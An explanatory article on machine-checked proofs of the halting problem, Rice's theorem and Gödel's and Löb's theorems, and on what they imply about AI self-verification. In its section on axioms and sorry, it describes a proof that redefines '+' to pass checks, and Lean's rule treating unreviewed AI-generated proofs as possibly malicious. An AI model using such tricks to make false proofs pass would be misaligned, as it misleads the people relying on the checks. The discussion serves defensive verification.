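# Machine-checked impossibility proofs and what they show about AI self-verification

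## What a proof assistant checks, and four meanings of self-verification

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The main proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light, HOL4 and Mizar. Mathematicians use them on proofs that are too long or too intricate for ordinary refereeing, and engineers use them to prove that software does what its designers intended. The idea goes back to 1967, when the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began to design Automath, a language for writing out whole mathematical theories so that a computer could check them.

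People have checked several famous impossibility results in this way. One is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Another is that a consistent theory (one that never proves both a statement and its negation) cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic. Since 2025 some authors have added their own theorems about AI and cited the machine check to support strong claims, especially that no AI can verify itself. To judge such a claim, a reader has to distinguish the theorem, the formal statement that the software checked, the hypotheses in that statement, and the conclusion about AI that the author states in English.

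### From a written proof to a verdict

In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk divide the work between a human and a machine. The human defines the concepts and supplies the proofs, and the machine checks that the definitions are well formed and the proofs are correct. An AI system can now do any part of the human's work, including writing the statement to be proved, but the machine's checking role stays the same.

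The division works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Whether a given statement has a proof is, in general, undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers the question correctly for every statement. But it is decidable whether a given text proves a given statement, since a program can compare each step with a short list of rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the basis of the whole technology.

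Here is a three-line theorem in Lean, adapted with new names from an example in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026):

```
theorem add_margin (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The first line is the formal statement. It names the theorem, introduces three arbitrary natural numbers, and lists two hypotheses, `hxy` (x ≤ y) and `hyz` (y ≤ z). A hypothesis is a condition in the theorem's statement that must hold for the conclusion to apply. The conclusion, x ≤ z + 1, comes after the last single colon. The word `by` begins the proof. The first step uses a library lemma on chains of inequalities to derive x ≤ z from the two hypotheses. The last step uses another lemma, which states that a number no greater than z is also no greater than z + 1.

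Lean's reference manual describes, in order, the stages between this text and the verdict. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion rewrites convenient notation into more basic notation. Elaboration then translates the result into Lean's core language, filling in everything the author left implicit. Commands such as `have` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that together build a single expression called the proof term. For the theorem above, the proof term is essentially `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)`, which applies one lemma to the output of another.

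The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects the finished proof. Lean uses the correspondence between propositions and types, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has its declared type. Mistakes outside the kernel can't let a false theorem through. According to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof term, which the kernel rejects. The kernel applies the same check whether the term comes from a language model or a mathematician.

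"Machine-checked" therefore has a narrow meaning. The kernel has accepted a proof of one exact formal statement, from stated axioms.

### The de Bruijn criterion

A proof assistant is a program, so it can have bugs. De Bruijn's answer was that a checker only has to test whether a proof follows a small number of logical rules, so the checker can be short even if the proof fills megabytes. A mathematician or logician can read all of a short checker, and a sceptic who doesn't trust existing checkers can write another. In Barendregt and Wiedijk's standard formulation, a system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can independently check its proofs. De Bruijn's own system, Automath, had no automation, so its users supplied every detail by hand. L. S. van Benthem Jutting still translated an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, into it in the 1970s.

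Meeting the criterion requires storing the proof, which early computers lacked the memory to do. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Robin Milner avoided this problem in Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. Its only initial values are the axioms, and only the rules of inference can produce new ones, so any value of the type must have come from the axioms by valid steps. The system can therefore discard the steps, but a sceptic then has no certificate to check elsewhere and has to trust the kernel that ran.

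Naskrecki points out in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that one incorrect inference function breaks an LCF kernel, one incorrect certificate checker breaks a kernel that checks certificates, and inconsistent axioms break both. The six systems in this table include both designs, as well as Mizar, which has no small kernel.

| Proof assistant | Logic | Kernel design | Impossibility theorems checked in it (examples) |
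|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Dependent type theory | Stored proof terms; several independent kernels | Halting problem, Rice's theorem |
| Rocq | Dependent type theory, without the law of excluded middle unless the user adds it | Stored proof terms | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| Isabelle (in its main version, Isabelle/HOL) | Higher-order logic | LCF | Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, Arrow's theorem |
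| HOL Light | Higher-order logic | LCF, with an especially small core | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| HOL4 | Higher-order logic | LCF | Rice's theorem |
| Mizar | Set theory | No small kernel; users trust the whole checker | Arrow's theorem |

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to nearly every other property of what programs do. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal theory can prove, and Arrow's theorem rules out voting systems that meet a short list of fairness conditions.

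Lean currently makes the most use of the de Bruijn criterion. Slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026) list the C++ reference kernel alongside nanoda and nanobruijn, both in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. The slides also point to a public site that hosts independent kernels. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. Comparing kernels is a practical safeguard, since people found bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026.

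Agreement among kernels does not protect against a fault in the logic they all implement. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, summarised in *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025), provides evidence about the logic itself. It proves that Lean's type theory is consistent if a certain extension of ordinary set theory is. The extension assumes, for each number n, that there exist n "inaccessible cardinals", very large infinities that ordinary set theory cannot prove to exist. Most set theorists regard this assumption as mild, but Carneiro later noted that his proof does not directly apply to Lean 4 because of its new features. The thesis also shows that, in the ideal version of Lean's theory, whether an expression has a given type is undecidable. The kernel uses a stricter, decidable test, which makes it reject some valid proofs but does not make it accept invalid ones.

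### Axioms, and what "no sorry" reports

An axiom is a statement that a whole formal development accepts without proof. Lean's mathematics normally uses three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction lumps together objects that stand in some relation, related objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given that a type has at least one element, one may pick an element from it.

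Lean's axiom of choice gives an element of any nonempty type, but no method for finding it. Lean's textbook describes the axiom as entirely incompatible with a computational reading of logic, because it produces data from a bare assertion that the data exist. Lean uses it to derive the law of excluded middle (every proposition is either true or false), so most ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on the axiom.

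Users can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check that they are consistent. In an extreme example, the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual declares an axiom `false_is_true`, which asserts `False`, and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because it follows from the axiom.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom on which the proof depends, directly or through other theorems. Colboubrani (2025) collected small examples, including a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 that depends on no axioms. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) shows all three standard axioms in the output for a short proof of excluded middle by cases. The command works from outside the logic, by inspecting the proof term as syntax, and no theorem inside Lean can state that another theorem is free of axioms.

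In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning and fills the gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves anything. The editor's check mark beside a theorem doesn't guarantee a complete proof, because according to Lean's manual it appears even when an earlier theorem that this one relies on has a gap. The axiom report does reveal such a gap. Authors who write that their development contains "no sorry" and uses only the standard axioms are claiming that the proof is complete from the stated hypotheses to the stated conclusion, and that nobody has added an extra axiom. The report can also contain entries showing that the proof relied on Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the result to mean what its authors take it to mean.

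Even a clean report can be trusted only if the author was honest. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0", which passed the standard checks and displayed on screen as written. Lean's manual now separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the intention behind them. For proofs in the malicious group, it recommends a tool named Comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, Comparator builds the candidate proof in a sealed environment, and the kernel then re-checks the exported proof against the trusted statement. According to Lean's page for the tool, users can list the permitted axioms and choose to run nanoda as a second kernel. A person still has to make sure that the trusted statement means what it should,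 which gets harder as the definitions get longer.

### Hypotheses do not appear in the axiom report

Consider a theorem with an absurd condition:

```
theorem anything (h : ∀ n : Nat, n = 0) (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (h 1) (by decide)

#print axioms anything
-- 'anything' does not depend on any axioms
```

The hypothesis `h` is that every natural number equals zero, and the conclusion `P` can be any proposition. The proof applies `h` to 1 to get 1 = 0, and Lean confirms by calculation that 1 ≠ 0. Any proposition follows from a contradiction, so `P` follows. `P` could be the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or "no AI can verify itself". The proof uses no `sorry` and no axioms, and every kernel will accept it.

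The theorem is a true conditional: if all numbers were zero, `P` would hold. In Lean, a theorem with a hypothesis is a function that turns a proof of the hypothesis into a proof of the conclusion, and the kernel has checked that function. To get `P` on its own, someone would have to give the function a proof that all numbers are zero. The axiom report omits `h` because the command collects only axioms, which are named constants of the development, and a hypothesis is a variable inside the theorem, like the x in f(x). If the author had declared the same false statement as an axiom, the report would have listed it by name.

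Whether an assumption appears in the report therefore depends on where the author writes it. To find out what a theorem assumes, a reader has to read its statement and sometimes the definitions behind it. For example, if an author defines a "verifier" as a record, one of whose fields is a condition on how the verifier behaves, then every theorem that begins "for every verifier V" assumes that condition, even though its statement doesn't show it.

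A milder flaw than contradictory hypotheses is to assume the conclusion, or something so close to it that the proof takes one step and shows very little. For example, `theorem restated (h : A) : A := h` is a valid theorem for every proposition `A`, and its axiom report is also clean. An author can rule out contradictory hypotheses by giving an example that satisfies all of them at once, and this example can be machine-checked. No mechanical test exists for hypotheses that restate the conclusion, so someone has to judge how much of the conclusion the assumptions already contain.

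### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Impossibility theorems share a common form: under conditions C, no object of kind K has property P. In symbols,

C → ¬∃x ∈ K : P(x).

For example, no rational number has a square equal to 2. Here K is the set of rational numbers, P is the property of having a square equal to 2, and C contains only the usual rules of arithmetic. The theorem is beyond dispute, but it covers only rational numbers, and the real number √2 does have property P.

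Applying such a theorem to an actual machine requires three further claims that the kernel does not check: that the machine is an object of kind K, that the conditions C hold in its situation, and that P is the property people wanted from it. If engineers would accept something weaker than P, the theorem is no reason for them to stop. For theorems about AI, most of the disagreement is over P. "Verifies itself" can mean at least four different properties.

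### Four meanings of "a system verifies itself"

1. A theory proves its own consistency.
2. A program correctly decides every question of some kind about programs, itself included.
3. A system proves that its own code meets a specification, that is, a formal description of what the program must do or never do.
4. A system approves its own successors.

Meaning (1) concerns theories rather than machines. Logicians can code the statements and proofs of a theory T as numbers, so that "no proof in T ends in 0 = 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic, Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove Con(T) if T is consistent and has enough arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms. Even if T did prove Con(T), the proof would give someone who doubted T no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. People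 who want grounds for trusting T look outside it, as Carneiro did when he measured Lean's theory against a stronger set theory.

For a given property Q of programs, such as "halts" or "never sends data to an outside address", meaning (2) requires a total certifier, which is a procedure V that always halts with a correct yes or no on every input in its domain, here all programs. V is a program too, so its own code is among the inputs. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem show that no such V exists for a great many properties Q.

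The impossibility proofs do not show that any particular program is beyond verification. For a single fixed program, the answer is either yes or no, so either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Finding out which is correct may be hard, and for some programs a given theory will never settle it, but that concerns what one can prove about a particular program. A verifier that may answer "don't know", or that handles only programs written in a restricted style, does not have to be a total certifier.

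Meaning (3) requires much less than meaning (2) because it involves only one proof that one program meets one specification. Self-reference alone doesn't prevent this, since writing a program that contains or reconstructs its own source code is a standard exercise. For example, a program without loops can produce a correct proof that it halts. It can print the routine proof that all loop-free programs halt, together with its own source code and the observation that this code has no loops.

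The choice of specification matters in meaning (3). Suppose the system is a proof checker for a theory T, accepting exactly the statements that T proves, and the proof about it must also be carried out in T. If the specification is "the checker accepts only true statements", a proof in T would show that the checker never accepts 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic. The specification "the checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of T" doesn't imply that T is consistent, because it leaves open whether everything provable by those rules is true. Both specifications could reasonably be called "the checker is sound".

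Even with the modest specification, a bug in the checker might let through a bad proof about the checker if no other program has checked that proof. De Bruijn's remedy was a second checker, written by somebody who distrusts the first.

In meaning (4), a system that can rewrite itself or design its replacement has to judge a program that does not exist yet and that will make judgements of its own. In the version logicians study, a system reasons in a theory T and adopts a successor only if T proves the successor safe. If the successor will also act on whatever it can prove in T, the natural argument for its safety needs the premise that what T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, sharply limits how much of that premise T can supply, because T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for statements A that it already proves. The obstacle comes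 from this method of approval, so a designer may instead have the successor reason in a weaker theory than T, require it to submit each proof to a fixed outside checker, or approve it based on tests, which involve no proof and give correspondingly weaker assurance.

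## The halting problem and Rice's theorem in proof assistants

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem both rule out total certifiers, which must always halt with a correct yes or no. Some authors cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Spivack's Lean theorem is presented with a similar-sounding claim, that no AI can fully verify itself. Both classical proofs are short, and working through them shows what they require of a certifier.

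### The halting theorem

In any ordinary programming language, a program's code is text, so a program can take another program's code, or its own, as input. Suppose someone has written a total certifier H for halting. Given a program p and an input x, H answers "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it runs forever.

Use H as a subroutine in a new program D, which takes a program p as its input:

1. Run H on the program p with the input p.
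2. If H answers "yes", loop forever.
3. If H answers "no", stop.

Let d be the code of D, and run D on d. In step 1, H has to determine whether D halts on d. If H returns "yes", D loops forever, and if H returns "no", D halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no total certifier for halting exists.

This is a diagonal argument, which builds an object that does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal procedure predicts about it. The proof requires H to halt with a correct answer on every input, including the pair (d, d). If H runs forever on that pair, D never gets past step 1 and H has given no wrong answer.

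The theorem still holds if the input is fixed, say at 0. Given p and x, one can write a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. This program halts on 0 exactly when p halts on x, so a certifier for "halts on 0" would yield a certifier for halting in general. Logicians call such a translation from one problem to another a reduction.

### Rice's theorem by reduction

Some programs take a natural number as input and either stop with one number as output or run forever. Such a program has the property "never outputs 1" if no input makes it output 1. Turing's original theorem of 1936 was about a very similar property. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) explains that he proved no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol. The halting problem is a close variant of this printing problem.

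Suppose V is a total certifier for "never outputs 1". For any program p and input x, write a program T that does the following on every input n:

1. Run p on x and discard the result.
2. Output 1.

If p halts on x, then T outputs 1 on every input and lacks the property. If p runs forever on x, then T never reaches step 2, outputs nothing, and has the property. V therefore answers "no" on T exactly when p halts on x. A program can always construct T from p and x in finite time without running T, so V would provide a total certifier for halting, which is impossible. Therefore V does not exist.

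The same argument works for any extensional property, meaning one that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If two programs halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs, either both have the property or both lack it. The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, contrasts questions such as "does this program have more than 150 symbols?", which a program can answer by reading the code, with "does it ever output an even number?", which concerns behaviour.

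Rice's theorem states that an extensional property has a total certifier only if all programs have the property or none do. To prove it, take an extensional property C that some programs have and others lack. Suppose first that the program that loops forever on every input has C, and choose a program g that lacks it. Change step 2 of T to "run g on n". If p halts on x, T now computes the same function as g and so lacks C. If p doesn't halt on x, T loops forever on every input and so has C. A certifier for C would again decide halting. If the looping program lacks C instead, the same argument applies to the property "does not have C", since swapping the two answers of a certifier for C gives a certifier for that property.

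The proof uses extensionality to transfer C from g or the looping program to T, whose code differs from both. The proof therefore does not apply to properties such as program length.

### Boyer and Moore's LISP proof

Boyer and Moore (1982) produced the first machine-checked proof of the halting theorem in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, which appeared in a journal in 1984. They believed it was the first machine-checked proof that a problem is unsolvable by machine. They suggested nine definitions and ten lemmas to their automatic theorem prover, which found the detailed proofs.

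A formal proof needs a model of computation, an exact definition of "program" and "run". Boyer and Moore chose Pure LISP, a small language in which programs and data are both lists, so one program can take another as input without encoding it as a number. They defined the language with a function EVAL, which takes an expression, the values of its variables, a library of program definitions, and a maximum depth N of function calls. The limit is necessary because every function in the prover's logic must terminate. If a computation exceeds the limit, EVAL returns a special value, BTM. A computation halts if EVAL returns anything other than BTM for some N.

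The logic also lacked "for all" and "there exists" over infinite domains, so it couldn't directly express "no program solves the halting problem". Boyer and Moore instead defined functions that turn any library containing a program called HALTS into a computation that HALTS gets wrong. Their theorem states that if HALTS reports "does not halt" within depth N, this computation halts within depth N + 1, and if HALTS reports "halts", the computation returns BTM at every depth. The theorem doesn't cover a HALTS that gives neither answer.

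The hardest part was the program CIRC, which plays the role of D. CIRC has to reconstruct its own expression, variables and library, pass them to HALTS, and then do the opposite of the answer. The first design failed if HALTS already used a subroutine named CIRC, because either the new program would change how HALTS behaved or the old definition would replace the new one. Boyer and Moore solved this by using a name that contains the entire library and so cannot occur inside it. Five of the ten lemmas only show that the new names don't interfere. The first attempts at a mechanical proof exposed errors in several of their hand proofs. The final run took 75 minutes of processor time.

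A reviewer then objected that Boyer and Moore had proved a theorem about only one dialect of LISP. If that dialect were weak, a program in a stronger language might still solve its halting problem. Boyer and Moore answered in *A Mechanical Proof of the Turing Completeness of Pure Lisp* (1983) with a machine-checked proof that their LISP can compute anything a Turing machine can. They admitted that some of their earlier formal statements of Turing completeness had been inadequate, and urged readers to compare the final one with the intuitive idea.

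### Carneiro's proof and the recursion theorem

*Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes a development of computability theory in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. The development models computation with partial recursive functions. These start from a few basic operations on natural numbers, such as adding one and packing two numbers into one, and are combined using composition, recursion, and a search for the least number that passes a test. A search may never succeed, so some functions have no value on some inputs. Lean's own functions always finish, so Carneiro represents a possibly missing value as a proposition that the value exists, together with a function that produces the value from a proof of that proposition.

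A program in this model is a finite expression, called a code, that records how to build a function from the basic operations. `eval` takes a code and returns the partial function that the code computes. Codes must also correspond to numbers so that programs can take them as input. The choice of numbering matters because the halting problem would become trivial if all halting programs had even numbers and the rest had odd numbers. Carneiro therefore attached one fixed encoding to each type of data and required that it add no computational power.

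Even "if" was difficult to define. The usual construction from recursion evaluates the first branch even when only the second is needed, so if the first branch loops forever, the whole computation does too. This is a problem for the diagonal program, which has to loop in one case and halt in the other. In Carneiro's solution, the "if" chooses between the codes of the two branches, which are numbers, and a universal function, which can run any code on any input, then runs only the chosen code. To build the universal function, he first defined a version with a limit k on the computation, which always finishes, and then defined the full version as a search for a large enough k. The four files have about 3,300 lines, of which only 354 are in the file with Rice's theorem and the halting theorem.

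The universal function also leads to the recursion theorem, due to Stephen Kleene. In Mathlib's version, for every partial recursive function f that takes a code and a number, there is a code c with

c(n) = f(c, n) for every n.

In practice, this means that a programmer can write "my own source code" in a program as if it were an available constant. The proof is a short construction. For any program e with two inputs, let s(e) be the one-input program that runs e with e's own code as the first input. Computing s(e) from e is simple text editing. Now let e be the program that, on inputs x and n, first computes s(x) and then f(s(x), n). Set c = s(e). Then

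c(n) = e(e, n) = f(s(e), n) = f(c, n).

The three equalities follow from the definitions of s, e and c, in that order.

Carneiro uses the recursion theorem to prove Rice's theorem without first proving the halting theorem. For the property "never outputs 1", his argument yields a program that obtains its own code, runs the supposed certifier V on it, outputs 1 if V returns "yes", and loops forever if V returns "no". V is wrong in both cases. The halting theorem then follows as a corollary.

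### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

The library's documentation, Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem*, includes Rice's theorem. Here is its formal statement, with new names for most of the variables:

```
theorem ComputablePred.rice (C : Set (ℕ →. ℕ))
    (hV : ComputablePred fun (p : Nat.Partrec.Code) => p.eval ∈ C)
    {a b : ℕ →. ℕ} (ha : Nat.Partrec a) (hb : Nat.Partrec b)
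    (aC : a ∈ C) : b ∈ C
```

- `C : Set (ℕ →. ℕ)` introduces a set of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. The dot after the arrow means that a function may lack a value on some inputs. C contains functions and not codes, so membership is automatically an extensional property of programs.
- `hV` is the hypothesis that a total certifier exists. `ComputablePred` means that a computable function returns the correct yes or no for every code `p`, here to the question whether the function that `p` computes belongs to C.
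- `a` and `b` are two partial functions, and `ha` and `hb` are the hypotheses that some program computes each of them.
- `aC` is the hypothesis that `a` belongs to C.
- `b ∈ C` is the conclusion that `b` belongs to C too.

By the theorem, if C has a total certifier and contains one computable function, then it contains every computable function. To derive an impossibility, let C be `{f | ∀ n, 1 ∉ f n}`, the set of functions that never take the value 1. This set contains the function that is undefined on every input but not the constant function 1. Both functions are computable, so `hV` must be false for this C.

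The hypothesis `hV` is not contradictory in general, because a procedure that always answers "yes" satisfies it when C contains every partial function. A companion theorem, `rice₂`, applies to sets of codes and takes extensionality as an explicit hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a set has a total certifier if and only if it is empty or contains every code.

Researchers have proved the same result in other proof assistants, using different models of computation. Forster's *The Rocq Library of Undecidability Proofs* lists developments up to Rice's theorem in HOL4 (2011), Rocq (2017), Lean (2019) and PVS (2020). Two of them use versions of the lambda calculus, a minimal language made only of functions.

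### Undecidability without a model of computation

Every one of those developments needs a model of computation and a coding of programs. *On Synthetic Undecidability in Coq, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Forster, Kirst and Smolka, 2019) avoids both. Every function definable in Rocq's logic without extra axioms is computable, so a property p is decidable if there is a Boolean function f with f(x) = true exactly when p(x) holds. There is no need to write f as a Turing machine. This "synthetic" approach would fail in ordinary Lean mathematics, where the axiom of choice provides such a function for every property, including halting.

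The drawback of this convenient definition is that Rocq cannot prove outright that any problem is undecidable, because its logic is consistent with the assumption that every property is decidable in this sense. Forster and colleagues prove reductions instead, starting from the Post correspondence problem. Each card in this problem has an upper and a lower string, and the task is to find a sequence of cards, with repeats allowed, whose combined upper and lower strings match. For example, the cards 0/01 and 10/0, in that order, give 010 above and 010 below. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm solves this problem for all sets of cards.

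For each set of cards in Post's problem, Forster and colleagues construct a logical formula that is valid, meaning true under every interpretation, exactly when the cards have a match. A procedure that decided validity would therefore solve Post's problem. To conclude that validity is undecidable, they explicitly assume that no procedure can list exactly the sets of cards without a match. An earlier machine-checked reduction from the halting problem of Turing machines to Post's problem supports this assumption.

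The definition of "undecidable" can also differ from the usual one. Forster and Larchey-Wendling (2019), in *Coq library of undecidability*, define a problem as undecidable if the halting problem reduces to it. A theorem that uses this definition establishes a reduction, and concluding that no algorithm solves the problem also requires the halting theorem.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Although "never outputs 1" has no total certifier, it is often easy to prove for a particular program. For example, a program that outputs 2n on input n never outputs 1, because 1 is odd, and a proof assistant can check that argument in a few lines. The same argument can cover infinitely many programs, such as all programs whose last step is to double a number.

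The halting problem is decidable for any finite set of machines, because a table of correct answers is itself an algorithm, but finding the right table is hard. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) found it for Turing machines with five states and two symbols, using a Coq proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts from a blank tape. The longest finite run takes 47,176,870 steps, so any machine of this kind that runs longer will never halt. No single algorithm can produce such a table for every number of states, because it would solve the halting problem for all machines.

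A procedure can also cover all programs if it may answer "don't know". The same collaboration wrote many such procedures. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that each specialise in one pattern of endless behaviour and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN.

A limited search cannot reliably turn every "don't know" into a verdict. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) consider a search that tests a limited number of candidates and answers "no" if all of them fail. Suppose the search looks for an input and a number of steps that make a program output 1. If it finds them, the run is finite evidence that anyone can check. If it reports "never outputs 1" whenever it gives up, their theorem implies that it is wrong about infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them in a table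 and obtain a total certifier, which the theorem rules out. A trained model that proposes better candidates will find more of the real cases within the limit, but infinitely many errors will remain.

Restricting the programming language can also help, if the restriction suits the property. In a language whose programs always stop, halting is trivial to decide, but "never outputs 1" may still be undecidable. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that, on input k, runs p on x for k steps, then outputs 1 if p has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This program always stops, and it outputs 1 for some k if and only if p halts on x. If the language also limits inputs to a finite range, a certifier can check the property by running the program on every input.

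Small differences between languages can change whether halting is decidable. Forster gives the example of machines that store two numbers and can add one to a number, or subtract one and jump to another instruction. Halting is undecidable if the machines jump when the number is not zero, but in 2022 Andrej Dudenhefner proved that it is decidable if they jump when the number is zero.

### A program that reports on itself

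The recursion theorem helps prove that total certifiers don't exist, but it also produces programs that correctly report facts about themselves. Let K be a checker that reads a program's code and returns "yes" if every output command prints a fixed number other than 1, and "don't know" otherwise. A "yes" guarantees that the program never outputs 1, because a program can output 1 only through an output command. K has no output commands, since it returns its answer to the program that called it.

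By the recursion theorem, a programmer can write this program, P:

```
program P(n):
  c := own source code
  if K(c) = "yes" then output 2
  else output 3
```

Let an output of 2 mean that P never outputs 1, and an output of 3 mean that this is unknown. The line that obtains P's source code needs only a stored copy of some text and instructions for assembling it, so it adds no output commands. When P runs, K finds only `output 2` and `output 3` in the code and returns "yes". P then outputs 2 on every input, which is correct. P has therefore used a correct checker on its own complete code to establish that it never outputs 1, a property that no total certifier can decide for all programs.

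Suppose we change `output 2` to `output 1`, so that a "yes" from K would make the program do the opposite of what K asserted. K finds the command `output 1` and answers "don't know", so the new program outputs 3 on every input. The program therefore never outputs 1, but K fails to verify this. A stronger checker could trace which branch the program takes and prove it. But if the program called that stronger checker instead of K, the stronger checker would fail on it for the same reason, provided that it always halts and never gives a false "yes".

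## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem in proof assistants

The recursion theorem lets a program use its own source code. A theory of arithmetic can refer to its own sentences and proofs in much the same way, and the theorems of Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) limit what it can prove about them. These theorems concern the first of the four meanings of self-verification, in which a theory proves its own consistency. Proof assistants checked proofs of Gödel's first theorem in 1986 and of his second in the 2010s.

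### The three statements

Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic, whose symbols are 0, 1, +, ·, < and =. We write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of the sentence A. A formula Prov(x) expresses that T proves the sentence with code x. It has the form "there is a number p that codes a proof of x", and a program can check in finite time whether a given p codes such a proof. Logicians call statements of this form Σ₁. We write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), ⊥ for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, and Con(T) for ¬□⊥.

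The versions below come from *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026), which describes the Foundation project in Lean 4. All three assume that a program can decide which sentences are axioms of T.

- First incompleteness theorem: if T extends the theory R₀, and every Σ₁ statement that T proves is true, then there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.
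- Second incompleteness theorem: if T extends the theory IΣ₁ and is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).
- Löb's theorem: if T extends IΣ₁ and proves □A → A for some sentence A, then T proves A.

R₀ is extremely weak. It contains the rules of equality, every correct sum and product of particular numbers, the fact that any two different particular numbers are unequal, and, for each n, the fact that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. It has no general laws such as x + y = y + x. IΣ₁ has the usual general laws and induction for Σ₁ formulas.

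The truth condition in the first theorem is stronger than consistency. If T is consistent, then by the second theorem T + ¬Con(T) is also consistent, but it proves the false Σ₁ statement that T has a proof of ⊥. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that is undecidable as long as T is consistent. Löb's theorem requires neither condition, since an inconsistent theory proves every A.

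### The derivability conditions and the fixed point

Gödel only outlined a proof of the second theorem. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays later gave a full one, and the standard proof now rests on three derivability conditions named after them. With T ⊢ A for "T proves A", they are:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because the code of any proof of A can be computed, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. By D2, T can prove that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 is a version of D1 that T itself proves.

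The other ingredient is a fixed point. For every formula θ(x) there is a sentence F such that

T ⊢ F ↔ θ(⌜F⌝).

To construct F, let β(x) be the formula "θ holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let b be the code of β, and let F be β(b). Putting b into the formula with code b gives β(b), which is F, so F is equivalent to θ(⌜F⌝). The proof of the recursion theorem used the same trick of giving a program its own code as input.

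### Proof of the incompleteness theorems

If θ(x) is "T does not prove the sentence with code x", then the fixed point is a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the fixed point, and so would be inconsistent. If T proved ¬G, it would prove □G, a Σ₁ statement. By hypothesis □G would then be true, so T would also prove G and again be inconsistent. Both cases contradict the hypothesis, because an inconsistent theory proves false Σ₁ statements. T therefore proves neither G nor ¬G, which establishes the first theorem.

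The second theorem requires T to carry out the first half of that argument itself:

1. T ⊢ G → ¬□G, from the fixed point.
2. T ⊢ □(G → ¬□G), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □¬□G, by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □G → □⊥. By steps 3 and 4, if G has a proof, then so do ¬□G and □G. T also proves ¬□G → (□G → ⊥), so D1 and two uses of D2 give a proof of ⊥.
6. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, the contrapositive of step 5.
7. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, from the fixed point.

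If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, and we have seen that only an inconsistent theory does that.

### Proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose T ⊢ □A → A. Take a fixed point L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A).

1. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)), from the fixed point and D1.
2. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → A), by D2.
3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 again.
4. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □L → □A, from steps 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ □L → A, from step 5 and the assumption □A → A.
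7. T ⊢ L, from step 6 and the fixed point.
8. T ⊢ □L, by D1.
9. T ⊢ A, from steps 6 and 8.

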